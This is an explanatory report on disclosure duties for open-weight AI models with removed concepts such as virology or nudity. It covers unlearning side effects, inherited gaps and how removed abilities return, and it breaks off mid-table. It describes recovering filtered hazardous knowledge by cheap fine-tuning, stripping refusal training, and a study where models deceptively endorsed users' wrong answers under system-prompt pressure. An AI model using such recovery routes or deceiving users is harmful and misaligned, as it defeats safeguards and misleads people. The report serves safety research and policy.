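# Disclosure duties when distributing open-weight models that have had concepts removed

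## What it means to remove a concept from a model anyone can download

Concept removal is meant to rid an artificial intelligence model of a chosen body of knowledge or ability. A developer might remove virology from a language model, or nudity from an image generator, and then publish the model for anyone to download. People who later adapt or use that model inherit the gap and often cannot see it. A disclosure duty would require someone to tell them. Whether such a duty exists, who owes it and what would satisfy it are unsettled, and the answers depend on how developers make and distribute these models.

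### Weights, training and open release

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that adapts the model to a task or a style of behaviour. It changes the same weights, and anyone who has them can do it.

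Training a model takes far more resources than copying one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, a standard data-centre processor. The finished weights take up about 61 GiB, which fits on a laptop's disk.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models are usually not fully open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Someone who downloads the weights can inspect every parameter, but the parameters aren't labelled by subject, and without the training data there is no list of documents to check for omissions. They therefore have to look for removed concepts by testing the model, which reveals gaps only in the subjects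 they think to test.

Developers also cannot recall open weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model's weights are open and are downloaded more than three million times a month. A hosting platform can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. Updates to open weights also work only if the people building on them choose to adopt them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A warning published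 a year after release has the same trouble reaching people who already have the model.

### Ways of removing a concept

Concept removal is defined by the developer's aim, since success comes in degrees. The forget domain is the set of tasks on which the developer wants performance to fall, and the retain domain is the set on which it should stay the same. Someone has to decide which tasks belong in each. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) defines six nested sets of viral material for models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The widest holds all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. Narrower sets hold only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, or of pathogens of concern, and the narrowest holds only those of influenza A. Two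 developers could therefore both report that they had removed viruses, even if one had removed far more than the other.

Pretraining data filtering means removing material on a concept from the data before the model first trains, so that the model never learns from it. Developers of text models typically search for telltale words and may then have a small classifier judge the flagged documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed about 8 per cent of their pretraining documents with a keyword list alone. Developers have also filtered the data for several published models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open,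 a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

A developer whose model has already learned the concept needs another method. Unlearning is removal by further training or editing of such a model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, describe the usual approach as an optimisation problem, which in simplified notation is:

minimise F(θ) + λR(θ)

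Here θ denotes the model's weights. F is a penalty that is high when the model performs well on a sample from the forget domain, and R is a penalty for losing performance on a sample from the retain domain. The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets how much R counts. A low value favours thorough forgetting at the risk of more damage elsewhere.

Methods differ mainly in the choice of F. Some push the model's predictions on the forget sample away from those of the original model. Others scramble its internal signals. Representation misdirection, a widely used example, steers these signals towards a random vector whenever the input contains forget material. Still others train the model to answer questions about the concept with a rejection such as "I don't know".

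"Unlearning" is a misleading word for much concept removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find the entry for a fact in a model's weights and delete it, as they could in a database. The nearest equivalent is to train a new model from scratch without the offending data. Even that doesn't guarantee what the model will output. A model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, because models generalise from their other training data. The paper therefore distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing certain kinds of output. Concept removal as defined above covers both, so a developer who says only that they "removed" something leaves it unclear which they did.

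It is also hard to confirm that a concept has been removed. *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), published by Ai2, the research institute that makes the Olmo models, describes experiments by Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach. They found that facts that appear often in the pretraining data are harder to erase, and that facts can appear to be erased from a model by one measure but not by another.

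In image generators, unlearning is usually called concept erasure. A typical method retrains the generator so that a prompt naming the concept produces roughly the picture a neutral prompt would have produced. Developers also combine methods. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a post by Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image models, describes removing nude and pornographic material from the pretraining data and then fine-tuning in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, including in requests to undress a person in an uploaded photograph. The company reports that the fine-tuning cut the models' vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions, though some remained.

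Maiwald and colleagues mention a newer technique that falls between filtering and unlearning. The developer arranges training so that knowledge of the concept collects in a small part of the weights, then removes that part before release. The developer can give the full version to trusted users.

A side effect is any change the removal causes outside the forget domain. Inherited degradation is a loss caused by the removal that persists in models other people derive from the published one. Recovery is the return of the removed ability, whether intended or not. The recovery cost is the training steps, data, computation or money needed to restore that ability to a stated level.

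### Refusal training and ordinary data selection

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data and later trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests and then measured what the copies could do. The company does not count refusals as a durable safeguard for open weights, because anyone can do the same fine-tuning.

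Users can tell when a model refuses to answer, but a model that has had a concept removed may still answer questions about it fluently, with nothing to mark the answers as guesses. The distinction is less clear when developers unlearn a concept by training the model to reject questions about it, which is mechanically close to refusal training. In that case, testing is needed to establish whether the knowledge is gone, whatever the developer calls the method.

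Ordinary data selection differs from concept removal in its purpose. Every developer chooses what to train on, dropping duplicates and junk and favouring some subjects over others, and every choice leaves the model weaker somewhere. On a multilingual examination, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting scored 85.9 per cent in Spanish and 62.4 per cent in Yoruba. A Yoruba speaker would want to know that, but nothing suggests that OpenAI meant the model to be poor at Yoruba, so this is not concept removal. Whether a duty to disclose should cover only intended gaps is a separate question that depends on the reasons for having the duty.

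### Why developers remove things

In debates about open release, the most common reason for removing a concept is that the knowledge is hazardous. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, any user can switch off an external filter, so a protection has to be in the weights themselves. Thinking Machines suggests that biology is a promising place to try this, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols, reagents and results that a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. It presents this as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that a capable model might work out what was filtered out and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight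 biological models* (2026) adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, which makes the removal part of the public argument that the release was safe.

Developers of image models mostly want to prevent sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, and sexual images of children. Copyright is another motive, as with the Spiderman pictures. Privacy is the oldest motive in the unlearning literature. From about 2016, researchers and policymakers proposed unlearning as a way to honour the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers and researchers still dispute how that right applies to a trained model.

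### The parties and the possible sources of a duty

The upstream developer removes the concept and publishes the weights. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, stores the files and displays their documentation. A downstream developer fine-tunes the published model, merges it with others, compresses it or otherwise changes it. The deployer makes the original or a derived model available to people, and the end user types the questions. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and a model can pass through many downstream developers, often in different countries. Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

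These parties communicate mainly through the model card, a document published with a model that describes how it was made, how it performs and what its limits are. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because many other organisations would build the systems around the models and make their own decisions about safety. A removal statement is the part of such documentation that covers what the developer removed, how they removed it, what effects they measured, and how easily the removed concept returns.

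A duty to write a disclosure could come from professional norms, licence terms, regulation or liability. Professional norms, the least formal of these, are the customs and technical standards that competent developers follow. Tse and colleagues cite a recommendation by TC260, a Chinese standards body, that developers and open-source communities work together on clearer responsibilities for disclosing risks. Licence terms set the conditions on which people may use the weights. For example, Black Forest Labs released its larger FLUX.2 models under a non-commercial licence and the two smallest under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Regulation can require documentation before anything has gone wrong, and a public authority can enforce it. Liability applies after someone is harmed, when that person asks a court for compensation and may argue that somebody should have given a warning.

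### An example: the laboratory assistant

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model and filters virology out of the pretraining data to prevent anyone from using the model to work on dangerous pathogens. It publishes the weights under a permissive licence. The model card has one sentence on the subject, stating that the developer filtered the training data for harmful content.

A firm of a dozen people downloads the model and fine-tunes it on manuals and reports to answer questions from clinical laboratory staff. The firm tests it mainly on blood chemistry and bacteriology, where it does well. A few of the manuals have chapters on viral tests, so the fine-tuning may have restored some of what the developer removed, but the firm has no reason to check. It sells the product to a hospital, which installs it on its laboratory's computers.

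A technician asks the model whether a negative HIV test taken ten days after exposure rules out infection. The model's answer is yes, which is wrong because the standard laboratory tests can miss an infection that recent. The technician passes the answer on, and nobody calls the patient back for a second test.

The error falls inside the forget domain, so it is not a side effect. The removal worked as designed, but it removed everyday virology along with the dangerous material. The developer knew about this gap but had never heard of the hospital. The hospital, which knew exactly how its staff would use the model, did not know about the gap. The firm could have tested for it if anyone had given it a reason to.

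One wrong answer does not prove that the removal caused the error, since language models also make mistakes on subjects that nobody has removed. To find the cause, an investigator would want an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data, which the developer may never have made. Maiwald and colleagues note that other researchers improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded viral genomes, but that nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filtering.

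## Side effects of removal and what derived models inherit

Measuring a side effect requires two models that differ only in whether the concept was removed. Unlearning leaves the developer with such a pair, because it still has the model it started from. A developer that filters pretraining data has to pay for a second full training run to get one, as O'Brien and colleagues did with small research models. Partly for this reason, most of the detailed measurements concern unlearning.

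### How an average hides a loss

The investigator asks both models the same questions and checks whether scores fall in the retain domain. Developers usually report retain performance as an average score on a broad test, most often MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. This average weights every question equally, so a drop in a field with few questions barely changes it.

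Suppose a retain test has 1,000 questions, of which 20 are closely related to the removed topic. If the topic is dangerous virology, those 20 might cover vaccination and hospital hygiene. Before the removal, the model answers 16 of the 20 and 784 of the other 980 correctly, which is 80 per cent in each group. Afterwards it still gets 784 of the 980 right, but only 4 of the 20. Accuracy on the related questions has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent, but the average has fallen only from 80.0 to 78.8 per cent. Even if the model got all 20 wrong, the average would fall by only 1.6 points. In general, if related questions make up a share w of the test and accuracy on them alone falls by d points, the average falls by w × d points, or 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 in this example.

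A fall that small is also hard to tell from chance. A score of 80 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a reader who sees only the two averages would have no reason to worry. Reporting the 20 questions separately helps, but 20 is too few for a precise estimate. If the model gets 4 right, its true accuracy in that field could plausibly be from 8 to 42 per cent. With 40 right out of 200, the range narrows to between 15 and 26 per cent. Somebody has to write the extra questions, and only the developer knows for certain which topic was removed and therefore which related subjects they should cover.

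### Lost knowledge in language models

The pattern in this invented example also occurs in real models. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a well-formed question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget data. Excluding questions whose answers are in the forget data keeps intended losses out of the count.

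Researchers examined models including a published version of Zephyr-7B from which hazardous biology had been removed using representation misdirection. They took keywords from the forget data, had a language model write harmless questions around them, and kept 105 after filtering. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 7.8 and the unlearned model 4.5. Of the unlearned model's answers, 45.7 per cent scored 1, which typically means an incomplete answer or gibberish. None of the original model's answers scored 1. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer even to a general question about how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. Its accuracy on MMLU, however, was only slightly lower than the original's, at 57.4 per cent compared with 58.5.

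Ko and colleagues tried three other unlearning methods on a different model, using a forget set about drugs, weapons and similar subjects. Between 32 and 75 per cent of the adjacent questions received the lowest mark. They also trained a language model to find questions that each unlearned model would fail. For the Zephyr model, 98.7 per cent of the 75 questions in the final set received the lowest mark. The search kept only questions the model had already failed, so this figure shows that such questions exist and that a machine can find them, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the definition of a knowledge hole to models that take images as well as text, where a hole can also arise from the combination of an image and a question.

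How a model is tested matters as much as what it is tested on. Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers to measure what each model retained. They repeated the comparison for two of the methods on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes the model's predictions on the material to be forgotten away from its original predictions, and RMU is the standard form of representation misdirection. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

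| Retained ability | Form of test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Written answer | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | Written answer | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The two models score about the same on multiple-choice questions, but the NPO model had lost almost all its ability to write out solutions to mathematics problems. The experiments on the Llama model suggest why, since NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters together and the model's most likely output was malformed text. A multiple-choice test records only which letter scores highest, so it can't detect this kind of failure. The comparison gives no scores for the original Qwen model, so it is unclear how much RMU lowered the model's modest IFEval score.

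The Olmo experiments that Ai2 described show the same split between formats. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found that Olmo-7B became worse at answering questions as unlearning went on, while its scores on shortened versions of MMLU and another multiple-choice test did not fall. They had seen something similar in small models trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. After they unlearned facts about some of these people, the models' accuracy fell by 25 per cent when answering questions about other people, but by only 10 per cent when completing those people's biographies. The models evidently still had much of the knowledge but had become worse at using it to answer questions.

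To compare common facts with rare ones, the researchers collected pairs such as countries and their capitals, or books and their authors, and counted how often the two names occurred near each other in Dolma, Olmo's training text. They sorted the pairs into three groups by frequency and unlearned 100 facts from either the most or the least frequent group, using the middle group as the retain sample. Typical facts in the top group occurred at least 100 times as often as those in the bottom one. Unlearning removed rare facts more thoroughly than common ones for the same loss of performance elsewhere. Sometimes the model stopped answering questions about a common fact but still labelled the fact as true when shown it.

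Removing a common fact as thoroughly as a rare one will probably do more damage elsewhere in the model. Everyday virology appears all over the web, whereas a specific laboratory protocol may appear in only a handful of papers, so removing virology broadly is likely to do more damage than removing the protocols. This is an inference from experiments on capitals and book titles, none of which tested hazardous biology. A downstream developer could not estimate the damage for a given model even roughly, because, as Ai2 points out, the analysis is effectively impossible without the training data.

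### Changes in behaviour

Removal can also alter how a model behaves on subjects it still knows. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, set out to remove a behaviour instead of a topic. Their two 32-billion-parameter models answered factual questions correctly when asked plainly, but often endorsed a user's wrong answer if the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, told them to please the user.

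One existing method trains the model to give the same answer with or without this pressure. On QwQ-32B, it cut the rate of deceptive answers from 66.6 to 0.7 per cent without lowering scores on GSM8K and MMLU, so the removal looked clean by the usual measures. Tang and Khanna then tested other behaviours that users might want to keep. The original model kept 27 of 30 secrets as instructed, while the altered model kept only 2, often revealing the others unprompted. Compliance with 500 checkable instructions in system prompts fell from 94.2 to 74.8 per cent, and compliance with the instruction never to use commas fell from 100 to 20 per cent. The second model showed the same pattern.

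The training examples had taught the models to respond as though the system prompt were absent. GSM8K and MMLU contain no system prompts, so they could not reveal the damage, but companies use system prompts to control almost everything about the chatbots they deploy. Tang and Khanna largely avoided the problem by adding ordinary system-prompt tasks to the retain sample and changing the training examples so that the model acknowledged the pressure before answering honestly. QwQ-32B then kept 28 of the 30 secrets, with deception at 1.0 per cent. The choice of method and retain sample had caused the damage, and a statement that the developer "removed deception" would apply equally to both versions.

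Another experiment shows that a model can have good forget and retain scores and still be unusable. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random vector used in representation misdirection with vectors for concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. With the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless request in the test, up from 3.8 per cent, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8 to 62.5. This effect was deliberate, and the refusal rate with a random vector was 4.8 per cent, so the result is no evidence that ordinary unlearning makes models refuse harmless requests.

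Some of the random-vector runs had effects that look unplanned. When Dang and colleagues asked one version of Mistral-7B to label positive reviews as positive or negative, 93.2 per cent of its answers were neither. The original model had always given one of the two labels. MMLU accuracy also fell by about eight points in that run, which would have given a developer some warning. In another random-vector run on the same model, with negative reviews, only 0.5 per cent of the answers were invalid. Results from one run of a method may not carry over to the next, so a developer has to test the particular model it intends to publish.

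### Finding losses that nobody thought to test

All these tests depend on someone guessing where the damage might be. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate the guesses automatically by comparing a model's internal features before and after the change.

The researchers run the same general text, about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), through the original and unlearned models and record the signals at one layer. A separate small network learns to describe both sets of signals with a shared dictionary of roughly 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might correspond to statistical significance or to religious writing. The researchers then measure how strongly each feature contributes to each model. A feature that is strong in the original but weak in the unlearned model suggests that something was lost.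 A language model reads the passages that activate the feature most, describes what they have in common, and assigns a subject.

Kassem and colleagues applied this to three models after using representation misdirection to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. They compared the subjects predicted to change with the MMLU subjects on which scores had changed. The predictions were 92 to 98 per cent accurate, against 47 per cent for random guesses. Further training on the passages most closely tied to the affected features partly reversed the side effects.

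The method is promising for deciding what to test, but so far it has succeeded only at the level of whole examination subjects. It has not been shown to find something like the 20 questions in the invented example. The researchers also say that it reveals correlations and cannot establish that the unlearning caused a particular loss. Downstream developers face a more basic obstacle because the comparison needs the original weights, so only the upstream developer can run it unless those weights are public too.

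### Side effects in image models

In image generators, the damage can be visible. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator. They wrote 5,056 prompts for 79 everyday objects, with and without a size, colour and material, and generated four pictures for each prompt. They then used vision models to check whether the requested object had appeared.

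Objects outside the forget domain appeared about 92 per cent of the time before erasure and between 53 and 68 per cent afterwards, depending on the method and the judge. Concepts close in meaning to the erased one were affected most. Erasing "red car", for example, also affected red buses. Properties could also move from one object to another. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. The loss is large even on average, but earlier evaluations commonly used only ten classes of object and some general measures of picture quality.

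It is unclear where the forget domain ends for nudity, the concept that developers most often want to erase. Researchers usually count nudity with an automatic detector called NudeNet. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) lists the categories it uses, which include exposed feet, armpits and bellies as well as genitals and breasts. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), one erasure method cut the number of bellies detected from 172 to 3, armpits from 169 to 2, and feet from 81 to 0. The comparison treats all of these as reductions in nudity, but they might be losses for a company that sells swimwear or illustrates physiotherapy exercises. The counts don't settle this, because they don't measure whether the model can still draw a bare foot when someone asks for one.

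The detector also makes mistakes. *TEA* (2026) describes NudeNet flagging clothed people because their shoulders or midriffs were bare. On one set of hostile prompts, NudeNet classed 67.9 per cent of the pictures from an unmodified FLUX model as nudity, while a second system, which judges the picture as a whole, classed only 11.5 per cent that way. A developer who tunes a removal until such a detector finds nothing may also remove much of the model's ability to depict ordinary anatomy.

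Filtering pretraining data can cause a similar problem, and Stable Diffusion 2 is the best-known case. Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, after using a classifier to remove explicit images from its training data. The classifier's threshold was so strict that it also discarded many harmless pictures of people, and users soon complained that the model drew people badly. When the company released version 2.1 two weeks later, it acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data. It had made version 2.1 by training 2.0 further, part of the time with a much looser filter.

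The case is good evidence of how a filter can damage a related ability, but comparing version 2.0 with version 1 doesn't show how much damage the filter did, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets prompts. The repair was fairly easy because Stability AI knew what it had filtered and still had the discarded images. Someone who had built a portrait application on version 2.0 would have had neither that knowledge nor the images.

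### What happens when someone adapts the model

A derived model starts with the published weights, including any gaps or damage the removal caused. Fine-tuning is unlikely to rebuild knowledge unrelated to the new data, so most gaps will probably persist.

Few studies have tested that prediction directly. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned their altered models for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions and found that deception stayed low, at 2.2 and 5.8 per cent. They did not report whether the models had become better at keeping secrets. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models for 250 steps on mathematics and text classification, but afterwards reported results only for the forget domain. Both experiments therefore measured how well the removal lasted, but they do not show whether its side effects also lasted.

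Ko and colleagues came closest to an answer when they tried to repair a model by training it on the questions it could no longer answer well. The average mark on the adjacent questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, close to its level before unlearning, but these were the same questions used for the repair, so the increase overstates how well it worked. A fresh search still found new holes, and 65.5 per cent of the questions it found got the lowest mark, compared with 89.4 per cent before the repair. A different training objective reduced that to 15 per cent, but 90 per cent of the model's answers in the forget domain were then harmful again. Repeating the unlearning with the discovered holes added to the retain sample did not solve the problem either, as the share of adjacent questions with the lowest mark went from 8 to 65 to 28 per cent over three rounds.

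Compression is the other change whose effects have been measured. The usual technique, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Fan and colleagues compressed models that had unlearned the content of certain books. With 4 bits per weight, the RMU model's score on material it was supposed to retain fell from 59.55 to 25.84, and the NPO model's fell from 55.31 to 48.79. The loss was much smaller in models that had unlearned hazardous biology, with MMLU accuracy falling from 0.60 to 0.56 for RMU and staying at 0.46 for NPO. Compression to 8 bits did little harm in either setting. The experiment did not include a compressed copy of an untouched model, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from compression alone. Still, retain scores for the full-precision model may be a poor guide to the compressed version that a deployer runs.

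None of the studies discussed here measured whether side effects carry over through merging or distillation, so the claim that they do is an inference. Merging combines the weights of several related models, often by averaging them. If all of them descend from one filtered base and none has since been trained on the missing subject, none can supply that knowledge. If one descends from an unmodified version, the merged model might regain some of what was missing, or it might be worse at both that subject and others.

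Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher's answers on a subject are guesses, the student is trained on those guesses, though its own pretraining may already cover the subject. Fan and colleagues mention distillation as a way to make unlearning harder to undo, which suggests that an intended gap can pass from teacher to student. Whether accidental gaps pass as readily needs a separate test.

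### Why a downstream developer may look in the wrong place

The firm that built the laboratory assistant might test it on viral diagnostics before selling it and find that the model does badly. The firm knows how it chose and cleaned the manuals and how long it trained the model. It also knows that fine-tuning can damage abilities a model already had, a problem common enough that Kassem and colleagues built their method to detect it as well. The firm would therefore suspect its own data first.

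The firm can check by putting the same questions to the model it downloaded. If that model does well, the fine-tuning caused the loss. If it does just as badly, the downloaded model already had the weakness, but the firm still can't tell a deliberate removal from an ordinary weakness, such as gpt-oss-120b's lower scores in Yoruba. A mixed result is even harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have repaired part of an existing gap and opened another.

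The mistake can be expensive because the firm might buy more manuals, train for longer or switch to a larger model in the same family that has the same filter.

### One base model, many products

Products built on the same base model can inherit its gaps. Tse and colleagues warn that unresolved flaws in a few widely used models could cause correlated and cascading failures across the applications built on them. They mean biases and security weaknesses, but the reasoning applies equally to side effects of removal.

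Comparing several products' answers is a weaker safeguard when their errors are correlated. Suppose a hospital consults three products that each get 10 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on 0.1 per cent of questions. If all the errors come from one gap in a common base model, the three will be wrong together on 10 per cent of questions. Comparing their answers then catches nothing, and their agreement may give staff false confidence. Real products would fall between these extremes, because each developer adds different data and makes its own mistakes.

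The more descendants a model has, the more widely a gap in it could spread. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked fine-tuned models to their parents to form family trees. Some of the trees are sprawling and include models fine-tuned from other fine-tuned models. Related models tend to have similar recorded traits, and model cards tend to become shorter and more formulaic with each generation, so a warning in the first card can easily be missing from the last.

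That study compared metadata and model cards, not what the models could do. It identifies how a gap might pass to derived models but doesn't show that any gap did. Tse and colleagues likewise give a reason to expect correlated failures but don't measure them. Measuring inherited degradation directly would take two versions of a base model, one with the removal and one without. Researchers would fine-tune, merge, distil and compress both in the same ways, then compare the resulting models on questions close to the removed topic.

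## How removed concepts come back

Fine-tuning and compression can pass on the damage a removal caused, and they can also undo the removal. To measure recovery, an investigator needs a test of the removed ability and a passing score. The strictest passing score is that of an otherwise identical model that never had the concept removed.

A removed concept can come back through deliberate retraining, in which someone collects material on the concept and fine-tunes the model on it. It can also come back by accident when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data or compresses it. A third route, outside supply, leaves the weights unchanged. A user pastes a document into the prompt or connects a search tool, and the model reads the missing information there. The ability then lasts only as long as that information stays in the model's context.

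Accidental return matters most for an honest downstream developer, because people who deliberately retrain a model to restore a concept, or supply the concept in a document, know what they have done. Suppose a publisher downloads an image generator whose developer has erased nudity, fine-tunes it on its own illustrations and sells it to schools. The publisher relies on the erasure and adds no filter. If fine-tuning has restored the model's ability to generate nudity, the publisher may first learn of it from a teacher's complaint. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ask whether responsibility in such a case should lie with the upstream developer, for failing to erase the concept permanently, or with the downstream developer who unknowingly reintroduced it.

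### Retraining a filtered language model

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The strong filter used only a keyword list, while a weaker version also used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep some of the harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

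The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer to the original questions scored 46 per cent, against 25 for random guessing, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that other language models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on general tests, though the researchers warn that removing so much data could have effects that standard tests miss.

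Researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 documents of the kind they had filtered out. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

The same amount of training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions either. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on forbidden material, quickly stopped working under the same training.

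The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no version withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

This weakness in the safeguard is useful to legitimate developers. The firm that built the laboratory assistant could connect it to a library of current guidance on viral tests, and the model could probably use that guidance to answer the question about HIV, without the firm restoring any virology to the weights. But to do this, the firm would need to know that virology was missing.

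Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10,000 steps costs about $50 if the documents are already to hand. They say the experiment recovered the lost performance within those steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models were still resistant. Either way, the computation is cheap, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the real obstacle is good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how closely the effectiveness of a truly dangerous dataset would correlate with the effort of building it.

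The result may not extend to every kind of concept. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get models that were as durable. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge.

### Retraining filtered protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, published a similar experiment on protein models. ESM-2 is a family of models that learn by filling in hidden amino acids, the units of a protein chain. The researchers trained their own versions from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data with a set of proteins removed.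 The removed sets were the four widest of six nested sets, ranging from all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 per cent of the sequences) to the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.1 per cent). At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest filters.

The models were tested on filling in hidden amino acids, predicting how mutations affect a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch. The mutation score measured how well the models' rankings agreed with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. At 3 billion parameters, filtering out all viral proteins lowered this score by an average of 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged across 186 experiments on other proteins.

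When the models predicted hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins, their error changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and a rise of 0.008 means that the model typically assigns the correct amino acid about 0.8 per cent less probability than before. Predictions of contacts in non-viral proteins improved slightly in the largest models. The performance lost on viral proteins grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models gained more from the viral data.

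Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of that loss. In the largest model with all viral proteins removed, they made up about 77.5 per cent of the loss on hidden amino acids, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. On mutations, they were the only family with a clear loss, which averaged 0.342 over six experiments. Agreement for the influenza family fell by only 0.018. This is probably because the unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, and filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. A developer who reported the average loss on "viral proteins" would therefore mislead readers about the effect on influenza.

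To measure recovery, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 435,000 viral sequences they had left out. They tested most models every 500 steps and counted an ability as recovered once the model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the dollar cost of recovery for models with the broadest filter. The costs for the smaller models, and for mutation effects, come from applying the study's price assumptions to its compute figures.

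| Parameters | Hidden amino acids | Mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 1 | under 1 |
| 150 million | about 1 | under 1 |
| 650 million | 14 to 15 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 billion | 47 to 79 | 16 to 23 |

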